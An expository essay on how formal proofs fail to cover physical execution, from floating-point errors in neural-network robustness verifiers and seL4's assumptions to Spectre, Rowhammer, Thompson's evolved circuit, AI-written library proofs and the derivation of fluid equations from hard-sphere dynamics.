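### An earlier attack on ordinarily trained networks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) had already produced false proofs without tampering with the network. They trained small networks on handwritten digits and colour photographs, using a standard method that makes networks more robust. They targeted MIPVerify, a *complete* verifier, meaning it should either prove robustness or find a counterexample. MIPVerify turns the question into an optimisation problem and passes it to a commercial solver, which works in floating point.

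Jia and Rinard start with an image that the verifier declares robust and darken it until it only just passes verification. They then find the point within the allowed radius where the margin is smallest, and randomly change its pixels by up to 0.0000002 (on a scale from 0 to 1) to try to make rounding errors change the network's answer. They tried 32 images from each dataset on five implementations of the network's convolutional layers, which apply the same weights to every patch of the image. Of the 320 attempts, 82 succeeded, including at least one against each implementation on each dataset. The fast Winograd algorithm, which has larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the successes.

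CROWN is an *incomplete* verifier, which means it sometimes gives no answer. It could not prove robustness for any of the darkened digit images, so it produced no false proofs about them. To get a false proof from CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to build a network with two scores. One was fixed at 0.0000001, and the other was always zero in exact arithmetic. CROWN certified the network as robust, but rounding could push the second score above the first.

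The attack on MIPVerify needed an input almost exactly on the verifier's boundary, and MIPVerify's solver gave no guarantee even about the exact output. Szász and colleagues showed that verification can fail without either condition. A verifier can bound the exact output correctly and still be wrong about the deployed network, and a change of environment can affect nearly every input. Jia and Rinard had anticipated part of this, warning that even verifiers that allow for rounding depend on details of how the network runs. They asked the designers of such verifiers to state those requirements.

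### Constructed networks and ordinary ones

The large failures come from networks that researchers constructed to cause them. The best evidence on ordinary networks is in Murray (2026), *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, which concerns a simpler kind of proof. If the margin changes by at most L for each unit of distance, and its value at c is m, then the network is robust at c whenever

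m > Lε.

L is a *Lipschitz constant*, and its computed value is usually well above the true rate of change, which leaves some slack. To see whether this slack was enough to absorb rounding errors, Murray tested a certifier that computes this check in exact arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof of correctness.

Murray found false certificates for three ordinarily trained 32-bit networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far below the 0.141 to 0.3 usual for these networks. At the usual radii, a search around every certified test image found no ordinary 8-bit image that received a different label. The search could have missed some, so this is evidence that none exist, not proof.

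Murray then altered the digit network by adding a million to the output of every neuron in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and L stays the same. In floating point the large numbers leave rounding errors when they cancel, as in the 2⁵³ trick but on a smaller scale. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the radius that the network labelled differently. Similar changes to a clothing classifier and a photograph classifier gave 204 and 370 false certificates.

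An exact-arithmetic certificate for an ordinary network is probably right at the usual radii, unless someone has tuned the input to the boundary. But nobody can tell from the certificate whether the network has been altered, because an altered network has almost the same margins and the same L. This matters most to a buyer who relies on the certificate because the network comes from someone else.

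### The repairs and their costs

Fixing the order of operations makes the network's output repeatable. *TAO* notes that libraries of reproducible operations exist, but they are noticeably slower and take considerable engineering work. For a proof to hold for the network as it runs, the verifier also has to use the same order and precision, or allow for the difference.

Verifiers that round soundly can leave many problems unsettled. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot (2026) ran several verifiers on nine small test problems with a limit of five minutes each, after turning off the quick searches for counterexamples that many tools run first. The processor version of PyRAT, which rounds soundly, settled one problem. Its graphics-card version, which has no such guarantee, reported two networks as safe although other tools had found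 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN made the same two mistakes on an ordinary processor, though it had answered the whole benchmark correctly in its competition set-up. Tsao and Talbot's own verifier, JET, rounds soundly on both kinds of hardware and made no mistakes, but it timed out on seven problems.

Fixed-point arithmetic removes the problem because it represents numbers as whole multiples of a fixed step, and whole-number addition gives the same result in any order as long as nothing overflows. Jia and Rinard describe a version that still runs on floating-point hardware. If every input to a neuron is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, the exact total is a multiple of s₀s₁. As long as the rounding error is less than half of s₀s₁, rounding the computed total to the nearest multiple recovers the exact answer. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural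 Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas encode the bit-by-bit behaviour of networks on integer-only processors, so that the proof is about the arithmetic the chip performs. However, developers must then use a network with coarser numbers, and Jia and Rinard noted that researchers knew much less about making such networks robust.

Another option is to verify the network's C code directly, without the coarse model. Manino and colleagues tested eight leading software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of them and a wrong one on 3 per cent, and they couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

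Murray's repair keeps the exact-arithmetic proof and adds a bound on the rounding. For a sum of n products, the computed result differs from the exact one by at most

γₙ × (the sum of the products' sizes), where γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1,

plus a minute allowance for numbers close to zero. Here u is the largest relative error of one operation, 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. The bound holds for every order of addition, so nobody has to list the orders. It can be very loose. For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic it allows an error of about 6, which covers both 0 and 1 but can't tell them apart.

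The errors then accumulate from layer to layer as the abstraction error does from step to step, except that each layer has its own stretching factor and its own fresh error. The new check is

m̂ − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where m̂ is the margin that the network actually computed at c. E₁ bounds the rounding error in that margin, and E₂ bounds it at any other point within the radius. A separate check rules out overflow.

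The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each method certified. The results in the last column come from replacing some worst-case estimates with measurements from an extra 64-bit run of the network.

| Test data | Exact arithmetic only | With rounding bound | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
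| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

For most of these networks, the rounding bound turns nearly all the exact-arithmetic certificates into certificates for the program as run. It works poorly for CIFAR-10 because the bound grows with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 inputs are about 207 times as large as the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass, whose network has the same design. Checking an input takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop. The 32-bit mode of GPUPoly, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, proved almost nothing on four of the five image datasets Murray tried.

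The method rejects every known false certificate and certifies nothing at the usual radii for the altered networks. It also certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, even for ordinary networks. The theorem assumes standard rounding and does not cover merged operations or specialised accelerators, which many deployed networks use. Murray checked the mathematics in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

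The verification competition has had to decide what counts as a counterexample. Earlier rules allowed a small tolerance in the specification, so one tool could prove a property while another found a "counterexample" to it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers ran every proposed counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If the output missed the specification's limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still got full points, but the organisers did not treat the result as evidence against a tool that had claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in such borderline cases always depends on the implementation.

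## A verified operating-system kernel on a physical chip

A proof about flight software or a neural network is of little use if another program on the same computer can overwrite the memory that the software or network uses. The operating system's *kernel*, the part with full control of memory, devices and processor time, has to prevent this. In 2009, after roughly 20 person-years of work, the developers of the seL4 kernel completed a machine-checked proof that its C code, about 10,000 lines, does only what its specification allows. On some processors the proof now also covers the machine code, so most of the remaining assumptions are about the chip.

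### From specification to machine code

seL4 is a *microkernel*, which means that it does very little. It manages memory, switches between programs and passes messages, and it leaves file systems, networking and most device drivers to ordinary programs. To use anything, a program must hold a *capability* for it, a token that the kernel issues and the program can't forge. A capability might let a program read a certain block of memory but not write to it.

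The proof connects four descriptions of the kernel.

| Level | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Specification | what each call to the kernel may do, with some choices left open |
| Design | the algorithms and data structures |
| C code | the layout of data in memory and every operation on it |
| Machine code | the instructions that the processor receives |

Each level is a refinement of the one above it. To prove this for a pair of neighbouring levels, the developers define a relation R(a, c), which holds when the fine state c represents the coarse state a. They then show for every kernel call that

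if R(a, c) and c can step to c′, then a can step to some a′ with R(a′, c′).

If each step of the fine level matches the coarse level, every run of the fine level has a matching run of the coarse one. The match often fails for states that the kernel never reaches, such as one in which a list in memory loops back on itself. Much of the work therefore goes into ruling out such states by proving *invariants*, facts that hold whenever the kernel finishes a call.

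The seL4 team's paper in *Communications of the ACM* describes a proof that went down only to the C code and assumed a correct compiler. The team later added tools that automatically prove that the compiled kernel's machine code matches the C. Because these tools check a single translation, developers can keep an ordinary compiler instead of using one like CompCert, whose proof covers every program it compiles.

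According to the seL4 project, more than 15 years of testing and use have turned up no functional defect in the verified code. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code, and in their assumptions about compilers and hardware. This is the project's own count, but it fits what we would expect from a proof that covers the links between formal levels but not the unverified code or the assumptions.

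### The published assumptions

The developers publish those stopping points in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*.

| Subject | What the proofs assume |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on Arm processors, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct. |
| Hardware | The chip works as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it. |
| Caches and address translation | The assembly code manages them correctly, and they have no effect on the kernel's behaviour. |
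| Boot code | About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a valid starting state. |
| Devices | No device that writes directly to memory overwrites the kernel. |
| Leaks | The model includes every channel through which information can flow. |

Virtual memory gives each program its own view of memory. The proof fully covers how the kernel uses it to keep programs apart. But virtual memory also affects how the kernel reaches its own data, and the developers worked out by hand which conditions make this safe. They then proved that the kernel meets those conditions. If they missed one, the proof would still pass the checker.

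The assumption about leaks applies only to the confidentiality theorem, and it is false, as seL4's developers acknowledge ("We know this not to be the case"). The theorem is still valid, but it rules out leaks only through the channels in the model, which include all storage inside the kernel but not timing.

### A correct refinement that leaks

Confidentiality must be handled separately because refinement doesn't preserve it in general. Refinement preserves any guarantee that no single run does anything bad, but a single run can't show whether a program keeps a secret. For example, a program that prints 1 may be revealing a secret bit, or it may print 1 every time. To tell which, we have to compare that run with one in which the secret bit has the other value.

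Suppose a program holds a secret bit, and an outsider sees its output.

```
specification:   output 0 or 1
implementation:  output the secret bit
```

| Secret | Outputs the specification allows | Output of the implementation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The secret looks safe at the coarse level because both outputs are possible whatever its value. The implementation is a correct refinement, since the specification allows everything it does, but it reveals the secret every time. Refinement may remove runs, and here it removed different runs for each value of the secret, so the possible outputs now depend on that value.

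A stricter definition of secrecy avoids this problem:

any two runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs.

If all pairs of coarse runs satisfy this condition, so do all pairs of fine runs, because each fine run matches a coarse one. The specification above fails the stricter test because it does not fix the output. A specification that always outputs 0 passes, and so does every program that refines it.

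The original seL4 specification let the scheduler pick any program that was ready to run, so an implementation could have made that choice depend on a secret. Before proving confidentiality, the seL4 team had to replace such choices with fixed rules wherever a program could observe the result. The team then proved the theorem for *domains*, groups of programs that take turns on the processor according to a fixed timetable. What a domain can observe in the modelled memory and registers depends only on itself and on the domains permitted to send it information. The theorem doesn't cover information flow between programs in the same domain, and it requires whoever sets up the system to hand out capabilities correctly.

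Even the stricter definition covers only behavior that the coarse level describes. For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, but first counts to a million if the secret bit is 1. It still refines "output 0", because the abstraction map discards the time taken, but anyone who can time the program can learn the secret bit.

### Spectre

A modern processor has many such hidden differences in timing. Reading from main memory takes about a hundred times as long as a simple operation, so the processor keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. It also predicts which way a program will branch and starts executing that path before the outcome is known, which is called *speculative execution*. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results and goes back to the branch.

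The instruction-level model omits the processor's guesses and its cache, which is acceptable for most purposes. After a wrong guess, the processor restores every register and memory value that the model includes, so the chip ends up in the state the model predicts and the commuting condition holds. But the processor doesn't restore the cache. Data fetched on the discarded path may still be there, and may make later reads of nearby data faster or slower.

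In *Spectre Attacks*, Kocher and colleagues showed in January 2018 that the traces left by speculative execution can reveal secrets. If a program checks that a request is within bounds before reading the data, an out-of-bounds read never happens in the instruction-level model. The chip can still perform that read speculatively, and timing can then reveal something about the value. Processors from Intel, AMD and Arm were susceptible.

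Spectre did not contradict any theorem about seL4, because the kernel still computed what its specification allowed and the developers had excluded timing from the confidentiality theorem. But it showed how much timing mattered. Before 2018, an engineer could have checked a program for operations whose duration depended on a secret, found none, and wrongly concluded that the secret was safe from timing attacks, because the leak came from instructions that the processor ran speculatively and then discarded.

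### Adding time to the model, or hiding it

*Hardware-software contracts* add the missing behaviour to the coarse level. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2021), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, define a contract as a rule that assigns to each run a list of what it may reveal. A cautious contract might list the address of every memory access, including accesses on wrongly guessed paths. Let contract(s) be that list for a run from starting state s, and let hardware(s) be what an attacker can observe on the chip. There are then two things to prove for all starting states s and s′:

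- Program: if s and s′ differ only in their secrets, then contract(s) = contract(s′).
- Chip: if contract(s) = contract(s′), then hardware(s) = hardware(s′).

Together, the two halves imply that two runs that differ only in their secrets look the same to the attacker. Programmers can work on their half without knowing how the cache is built, and chip designers can work on theirs without knowing the program. A program that uses a secret to choose a table entry violates the software half, because the address it reads depends on the secret.

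Proving that the chip satisfies the contract is the harder half. Guarnieri and colleagues proved it for simplified processors with various defences. Manufacturers keep the designs of commercial processors confidential, so outside researchers mostly have to test for violations, and they have found some. A contract also covers only the observations that its writers anticipated. In 2022 the Hertzbleed attack exploited the way some processors adjust their clock speed to their power consumption, which depends on the data. Two runs with identical instructions and addresses can then take different amounts of time.

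*Time protection* has the operating system remove the timing differences, without changing the programs. Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2019), in *Time Protection*, built a version of seL4 that gives each domain its own part of the shared cache and its own copy of the kernel. When a domain's turn ends, the kernel clears the processor's smaller caches and other hidden records, then waits until a fixed time before starting the next domain, because the time needed for clearing varies. This works only if the hardware lets the kernel clear everything. Some of the chips they tested didn't, and part of the leak remained. The method also doesn't prevent domains running at the same time on different processor cores from slowing each other down by competing for the connection to main memory. It also slows the system somewhat.

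### Rowhammer

Rowhammer changes a computation's results, whereas the cache only reveals information. Main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells packed into rows. Accessing one row many times in quick succession can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until a bit flips from 0 to 1 or back. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim et al., 2014) reports that this caused errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules tested.

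Nearly every proof about software assumes that memory keeps a value until something writes to it. seL4's proof that programs can't alter each other's data relies on this assumption, which is false if a program can flip bits in another program's memory without writing to them. Spectre affected only the theorem about secrecy, but none of the theorems applies when memory changes without a write.

Most work on Rowhammer concerned ordinary computer memory until *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated it on a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most neural networks. Researchers at the University of Toronto tested four banks of memory on an Nvidia A6000 and obtained eight bit flips, with at least one in each bank. They then tested the effect on networks that recognise objects in photographs, and SecurityWeek reported that a single flipped bit could reduce a network's accuracy from 80 per cent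 to 0.1 per cent. Random guessing would also achieve 0.1 per cent on the standard version of this task, which has a thousand possible labels.

A single flipped bit can matter so much because of how computers store numbers. A 16-bit floating-point number has five exponent bits, and switching the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768, and its product then dominates the sums in later layers. A robustness certificate does not protect against this, because it treats the weights as constants and considers only changes to the input.

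In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues point out that the Toronto study's eight bit flips on one card are weak evidence about graphics processors in general. They also demonstrate attacks that start on the graphics processor and reach other parts of the computer.

Nvidia advised switching on error correction, which stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and undo a flip. The simplest scheme stores every bit three times and takes a majority vote, which corrects one flip but gives a wrong answer with no warning if two of the three copies flip. Real codes need far fewer extra bits but have a similar limit. A common type corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two, but three or more can go undetected. Researchers in Amsterdam showed in 2018 that Rowhammer could cause such undetected flips in servers with error-correcting memory. So error correction restores the premise about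 memory only up to a certain number of errors, and it reduces speed and usable memory.

A proof can also allow for faults directly. *LAPSE* (2026) describes a tool for proving properties of machine code on a processor model that may skip instructions. The proof then covers every run with or without the permitted skips. Adding skips to the model is the same repair as adding the missing transition to the tank's coarse model. It makes the proof harder because there are many more runs to consider. There are also faults other than skipped instructions, such as flipped bits in memory.

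### Thompson's circuit

Attackers look for physical effects that the model omits. A search can also find them by accident, as Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex discovered in 1996.

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of identical cells whose functions and connections the user sets by loading a string of bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock to time the signal, but Thompson supplied none. He also limited the circuit to a 10-by-10 corner of cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. A signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts a ten-thousandth of a second, so the circuit had to measure times tens of thousands of times longer than the delay through a single cell.

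An evolutionary algorithm found the design. It started with 50 random strings, loaded each onto the real chip, played the tones and scored how well the output distinguished the tones. It then recombined and mutated the best strings to make the next generation. After a few thousand generations, the circuit did the task almost perfectly.

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes how Thompson fixed the circuit's cells at a constant value, one at a time, to see which ones mattered. About two thirds of them made no difference. A few of the others had no chain of connections to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when they were fixed. Thompson suggested that they acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring wires, but nobody fully established the mechanism.

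In the digital model of the chip, a cell with no path to the output provably can't affect the output. The model's abstraction map turns voltages into bits. In one common standard for five-volt logic, a chip must send a 0 as at most 0.4 volts, and a receiver must accept anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0, so 0.4 volts of interference does no harm. Clocked designs also wait for voltages to settle before reading them. The commuting condition holds because of these rules. Thompson had deliberately dropped the clock, and the score didn't reward circuits for keeping their voltages near 0 or 5.

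The digital model also implies that a design works equally well anywhere on the chip. When Thompson moved the circuit to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent and took another hundred generations to recover. The circuit worked over a range of about 10 °C, roughly the temperatures it was exposed to during evolution, and deteriorated outside that range.

Why would a search find behaviour that ordinary engineering almost never encounters? Write the measured score of a design d as

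measured(d) = modelled(d) + gap(d),

where the gap is whatever the model leaves out. An engineer who designs by the model picks a circuit with a high modelled score, and has no reason to end up with an unusual gap. A search that uses the measured score favours both terms equally. Suppose that one design in 50,000 has a gap large enough to help. An engineer who builds ten circuits will probably never see one. A search that tries 200,000 designs at random will meet about four, and will keep them if they score well. Evolution does better than random trial, because it can also accumulate gaps that are too small to be useful alone.

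For the same reason, evidence that a model fits ordinary designs is weak evidence that it fits designs found by a search. Bird and Layzell, two of Thompson's colleagues at Sussex, found another example in 2002 when they tried to evolve an oscillator. Some of the successful circuits were radio receivers that picked up a signal from nearby computers instead of generating their own.

One remedy is to restrict the search to designs that obey the digital rules, but this gives up any benefit from physical effects outside those rules. Thompson later tried scoring each design on several chips at different temperatures. Designs that depended on one chip's quirks no longer scored well, and the search produced a circuit that worked in all the tested conditions. This method guards only against the variations that the experimenter includes.

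### Proofs for 123 software libraries

An AI system that writes proofs searches for text that the proof checker will accept. A sound checker will reject any supposed proof of a false statement about the model, but a careless specification may have an easy proof that gives users no useful information. People therefore need to set the specification and the machine model separately from the search.

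In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem published machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude wrote proofs of security properties for the libraries' compiled code. The specifications came from existing *fuzz tests*, small programs that run a library on many unusual inputs to see if it crashes. The proofs cover every input up to a size limit, including those a fuzz test would not try.

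There are 239 theorems of this kind, one for each entry point into a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives their scope. For any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, provided that:

- it is the particular compiled program that Claude analysed, which enters the library at the given point;
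- it runs as a single thread, with all its code in one file;
- it runs on a RISC-V processor under Linux, both behaving as modelled;
- it has a fixed amount of memory.

RISC-V is an open processor design that is simpler to model than the processors in most computers. The proof assistant Rocq checked every proof. The project took a few weeks, compared with about 20 person-years for seL4, but seL4's proof shows much more. As with the Airbus flight-control proof, showing that the software doesn't crash doesn't show that its results are right.

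OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, which reads XML files. Where Claude had to change a library before verifying it, the theorem applies to the corrected version, and older copies still have the bug. Claude could not verify some targets, and Anthropic published their specifications so that others could try.

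Most people who use these libraries run them on x86 or Arm processors, often in programs with several threads. The machine code on those processors is different, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. The theorem is still good evidence, since a mistake in the source code that can corrupt memory on one processor can usually do so on another. Spectre would not make the theorem false even on the modelled machine, because a crash is a property of a single run. Rowhammer could make it false by changing an instruction or a pointer in memory. OpenNET lists abnormal hardware behaviour, threads and dynamic linking (loading parts of a program's code only when it runs) among the things the proofs leave out.

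Verifying compiled code closes some of the gaps left by proofs about source code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes fuzz testing a verified version of the compression library zlib, written in the language Lean. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find a buffer overflow in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on, which the proof had assumed was correct. A proof about the whole binary has to account for the runtime, because the runtime is part of the binary. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a reason to verify binaries, along with no longer having to trust the compiler. Leip's team proved the behaviour of a complete Linux program on 64-bit x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V and much more common.

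People still have to read the specification and the model of the processor. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of proof by AI agents for the messaging protocol Signal. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that the reader must trust. Those lines are about 0.4% of the total, but they are more than twice the length of seL4's verified code, and a mistake in them could make a correct proof irrelevant to the real program.

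Testing can catch some of these mistakes. In another part of Anthropic's project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. To validate that description against CPython itself, which the proof could not do, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases. The other 850 or so were edge cases the researchers already knew about.

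## A gas described by particles and by fluid equations

The fluid equations treat air as a continuous substance. Air was not designed to follow them, as chips are designed to follow digital rules, but engineers relied on them long before anyone could derive them from the motion of molecules. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for such a derivation as part of the sixth of his 23 problems. *Hilbert's Sixth Problem* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2025) gives one for a dilute gas of hard spheres. The link it proves holds in a limit and with high probability, so it is weaker than the refinements that connect a kernel to its machine code.

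### Three levels

At the finest level, N identical spheres of diameter ε move through a box of side 1. A sphere that leaves through one face comes back in through the opposite face, so there are no walls. Each sphere travels in a straight line until it touches another, and then the two bounce without losing energy. If their velocities are v and w, and ω is the direction of the line between their centres, the new velocities are

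v′ = v − ((v − w)·ω)ω and w′ = w + ((v − w)·ω)ω.

The middle level keeps only a density f(t, x, v), which gives the share of spheres near position x with velocity near v at time t. Ludwig Boltzmann proposed an equation for it in 1872:

∂f/∂t + v·∇f = κ ∫∫ [f(v′)f(w′) − f(v)f(w)] ((v − w)·ω)₊ dω dw.

The left side describes spheres moving freely. On the right, the first product counts collisions that give a sphere the velocity v, and the second counts collisions that change a sphere's velocity from v to another value. The subscript + means that negative values count as zero, and κ sets how often spheres collide. The number of collisions depends on the joint density of pairs of spheres. Boltzmann replaced the joint density with a product of two single densities, which is correct only if spheres that are about to collide are independent. Physicists call this assumption *molecular chaos*.

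The coarsest level has just a density ρ, a mean velocity u and a temperature T at each point. All three are averages of f:

ρ = ∫ f dv, ρu = ∫ v f dv, 3ρT = ∫ |v − u|² f dv.

The Euler equations describe how these quantities change in a fluid without friction, and the Navier–Stokes equations add viscosity.

### How dilute, and how many collisions

If spheres move at a speed of about 1, each sweeps out a tube of length 1 and cross-section about ε² in one unit of time. It therefore meets about Nε² others. The *Boltzmann–Grad scaling*, named after Boltzmann and Harold Grad, keeps

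κ = Nε²

fixed while N grows without limit and ε shrinks to zero. Making the spheres ten times smaller then requires a hundred times as many of them. Each sphere collides as often as before, but the spheres together fill a tenth as much of the box, since their share of the volume is roughly Nε³ = κε.

A sphere's *mean free path*, the average distance it travels between collisions, is about 1/κ. The *Knudsen number* is the mean free path divided by the length that matters for the problem, such as the width of a pipe. Fluid equations apply only when the Knudsen number is small, so that molecules collide many times before they travel far enough for conditions to change.

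| Quantity | Air at sea level in a one-metre box |
|---|---|
| Number of molecules, N | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Diameter, ε | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ m |
| κ = Nε² | about 3.4 million |
| Mean free path | about 0.07 micrometres |
| Knudsen number | about 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Share of the volume filled | about 0.07 per cent |

### Fifty years at a fraction of a collision

Oscar Lanford proved in 1975 that Boltzmann's equation follows from the motion of the spheres in the Boltzmann–Grad limit, if the spheres start out nearly independent. But the proof works only for a very short time, which Gallagher, Saint-Raymond and Texier, in *From Newton to Boltzmann*, describe as a fraction of the average time to a first collision. In ordinary air, where a molecule collides several billion times a second, that is less than a billionth of a second.

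The limit on time comes from Lanford's method, which writes the density at time t as a sum over possible collision histories. The terms with m collisions add up to at most about (Ct)ᵐ, where C depends on the initial density, so the sum is guaranteed to converge only while Ct < 1. Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Derivation of the Boltzmann Equation from Hard-Sphere Dynamics*, compare this to solving df/dt = f². Starting from 1, the solution is 1/(1 − t) = 1 + t + t² + …, which becomes infinite at t = 1. The density of the real gas does not become infinite this way, because collisions remove spheres from each velocity as well as adding them. Lanford's bound does not use that cancellation.

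The fluid equations could not be derived from Lanford's theorem, because the theorem holds only for a time too short for the average sphere to collide once. The fluid equations appear as κ goes to infinity, when each sphere collides an unlimited number of times.

Deng and Hani had solved a similar problem for interacting waves by cutting a long time into short layers. Mihai explains in *How a Fried-Chicken Question Helped a Mathematician Cut Through Time* that this isn't enough by itself, because treating the particles as independent again at the start of each layer would ignore the correlations that earlier collisions had created. Working with Ma, Deng and Hani split the description at the start of every layer into two parts. The first treats the particles as independent, and they compare it directly with the solution of Boltzmann's equation. The second contains the correlations, and they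 expand only this part further into collision histories.

They represent each history as a graph with collisions as its nodes. A loop appears when spheres that already share a history meet again. Bodineau and colleagues explain how the estimate works. There are at most about Cᵐmᵖ graphs with m nodes and p loops, and the proof handles very large graphs separately, so m is never more than a power of log(1/ε). Each loop needs a coincidence, which contributes a factor of about ε to some fixed power γ. For some constant K, the loops therefore contribute about

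(log(1/ε)ᴷ · ε^γ)ᵖ,

which goes to zero because a power of ε shrinks faster than any power of its logarithm grows. Short layers keep the remaining factor Cᵐ under control. The hard part is the bound for each loop, since loops can be entangled so that one coincidence produces several of them. Most of the proof is an algorithm for cutting the graphs into pieces that avoid counting the same coincidence twice.

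Their first proof, in 2024, was for a gas in infinite space, where a fixed group of spheres can collide only a limited number of times before flying apart. In the box the spheres can keep colliding, so the 2025 paper needed a new cutting algorithm.

### What the theorem assumes

Deng and colleagues start the spheres at random, independent except that they can't overlap. They assume that Boltzmann's equation has a solution up to the time of interest, and that this solution stays below a fixed bound and has few very fast particles. They also assume that the initial density varies smoothly in space. The true density then differs from the Boltzmann density by at most ε^θ in total, for some fixed θ > 0. The same bound holds for the joint density of any group of up to log(1/ε) spheres.

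The fluid equations follow by combining this with older theorems about Boltzmann's equation. The simplest order of limits is to let ε go to zero with κ fixed, and then let κ go to infinity. As collisions become more frequent, f approaches the *local Maxwellian*

f = ρ/(2πT)^(3/2) · exp(−|v − u|²/2T),

a bell curve in velocity that depends only on the three fluid quantities. Deng and colleagues obtain the Euler equations for a compressible gas in this way. They also obtain the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations for slow flows close to equilibrium, watched for a correspondingly longer time.

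Both results require the fluid equations to have a smooth solution, and hold only as long as that solution exists. They therefore don't cover the shock wave in front of a supersonic aircraft, where the density jumps. Boltzmann's equation has a similar gap. Mathematicians have known since 1989 that it always has very weak solutions, but they don't know whether those solutions are unique. They have proved that good solutions last forever when the gas is near equilibrium, so in that case the derivation holds for any fixed length of time.

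### Gases, but not water

In the best-known published objection, *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, Gao (2025) accepts the mathematics but points out that the spheres fill a fraction of the box that shrinks to zero, so the limit describes a very dilute gas even when collisions are frequent. Gao also argues that molecular chaos fails in dense fluids, so a derivation through Boltzmann's equation is unsuitable for them.

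Gao is right about the scope. *Some Considerations on the Fluid-Dynamical Limit of Particle Systems*, a specialist review by Pulvirenti and Simonella (2026), reaches much the same view, though it calls the derivation a landmark. To use the Euler equations, one must specify how the pressure p depends on density and temperature. The route through Boltzmann's equation always gives p = ρT, the law for a perfect gas. In water the pressure also depends on the forces between molecules, so the theorem gives the wrong equations for water. The proof does not cover dense fluids, so the failure of chaos there is not a flaw in it. The limit also suits air fairly well, because air's molecules fill less than a thousandth of the space.

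A derivation for dense fluids would keep Nε³ fixed instead of Nε². It would have to show that each small region, containing a great many molecules, settles into thermal equilibrium. Nobody can prove this for ordinary mechanical systems. Pulvirenti and Simonella note that a full proof exists when random noise is added to the motion. Without noise, proofs exist only for special systems, such as rods that move along a line.

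Hard spheres are a simplification too. In *Long Time Derivation of the Boltzmann Equation from Dynamics of Short-Range Potentials* (November 2026), Deng, Jiang and Wu replaced them with particles that repel each other smoothly within a distance ε. Collisions then take time, so a third particle can arrive before the first two have separated, and a few particles may interact an unlimited number of times. They treat such a series of interactions as one object and record in detail only how it begins and ends. They again reach arbitrarily long times with an error of at most ε^θ, but only for the step to Boltzmann's equation and only in infinite space. They also describe a preprint that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, which allows some attraction between particles but gives no rate of convergence. Forces between real molecules never quite vanish with distance, and Bodineau and colleagues list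 the derivation for such forces as an open problem.

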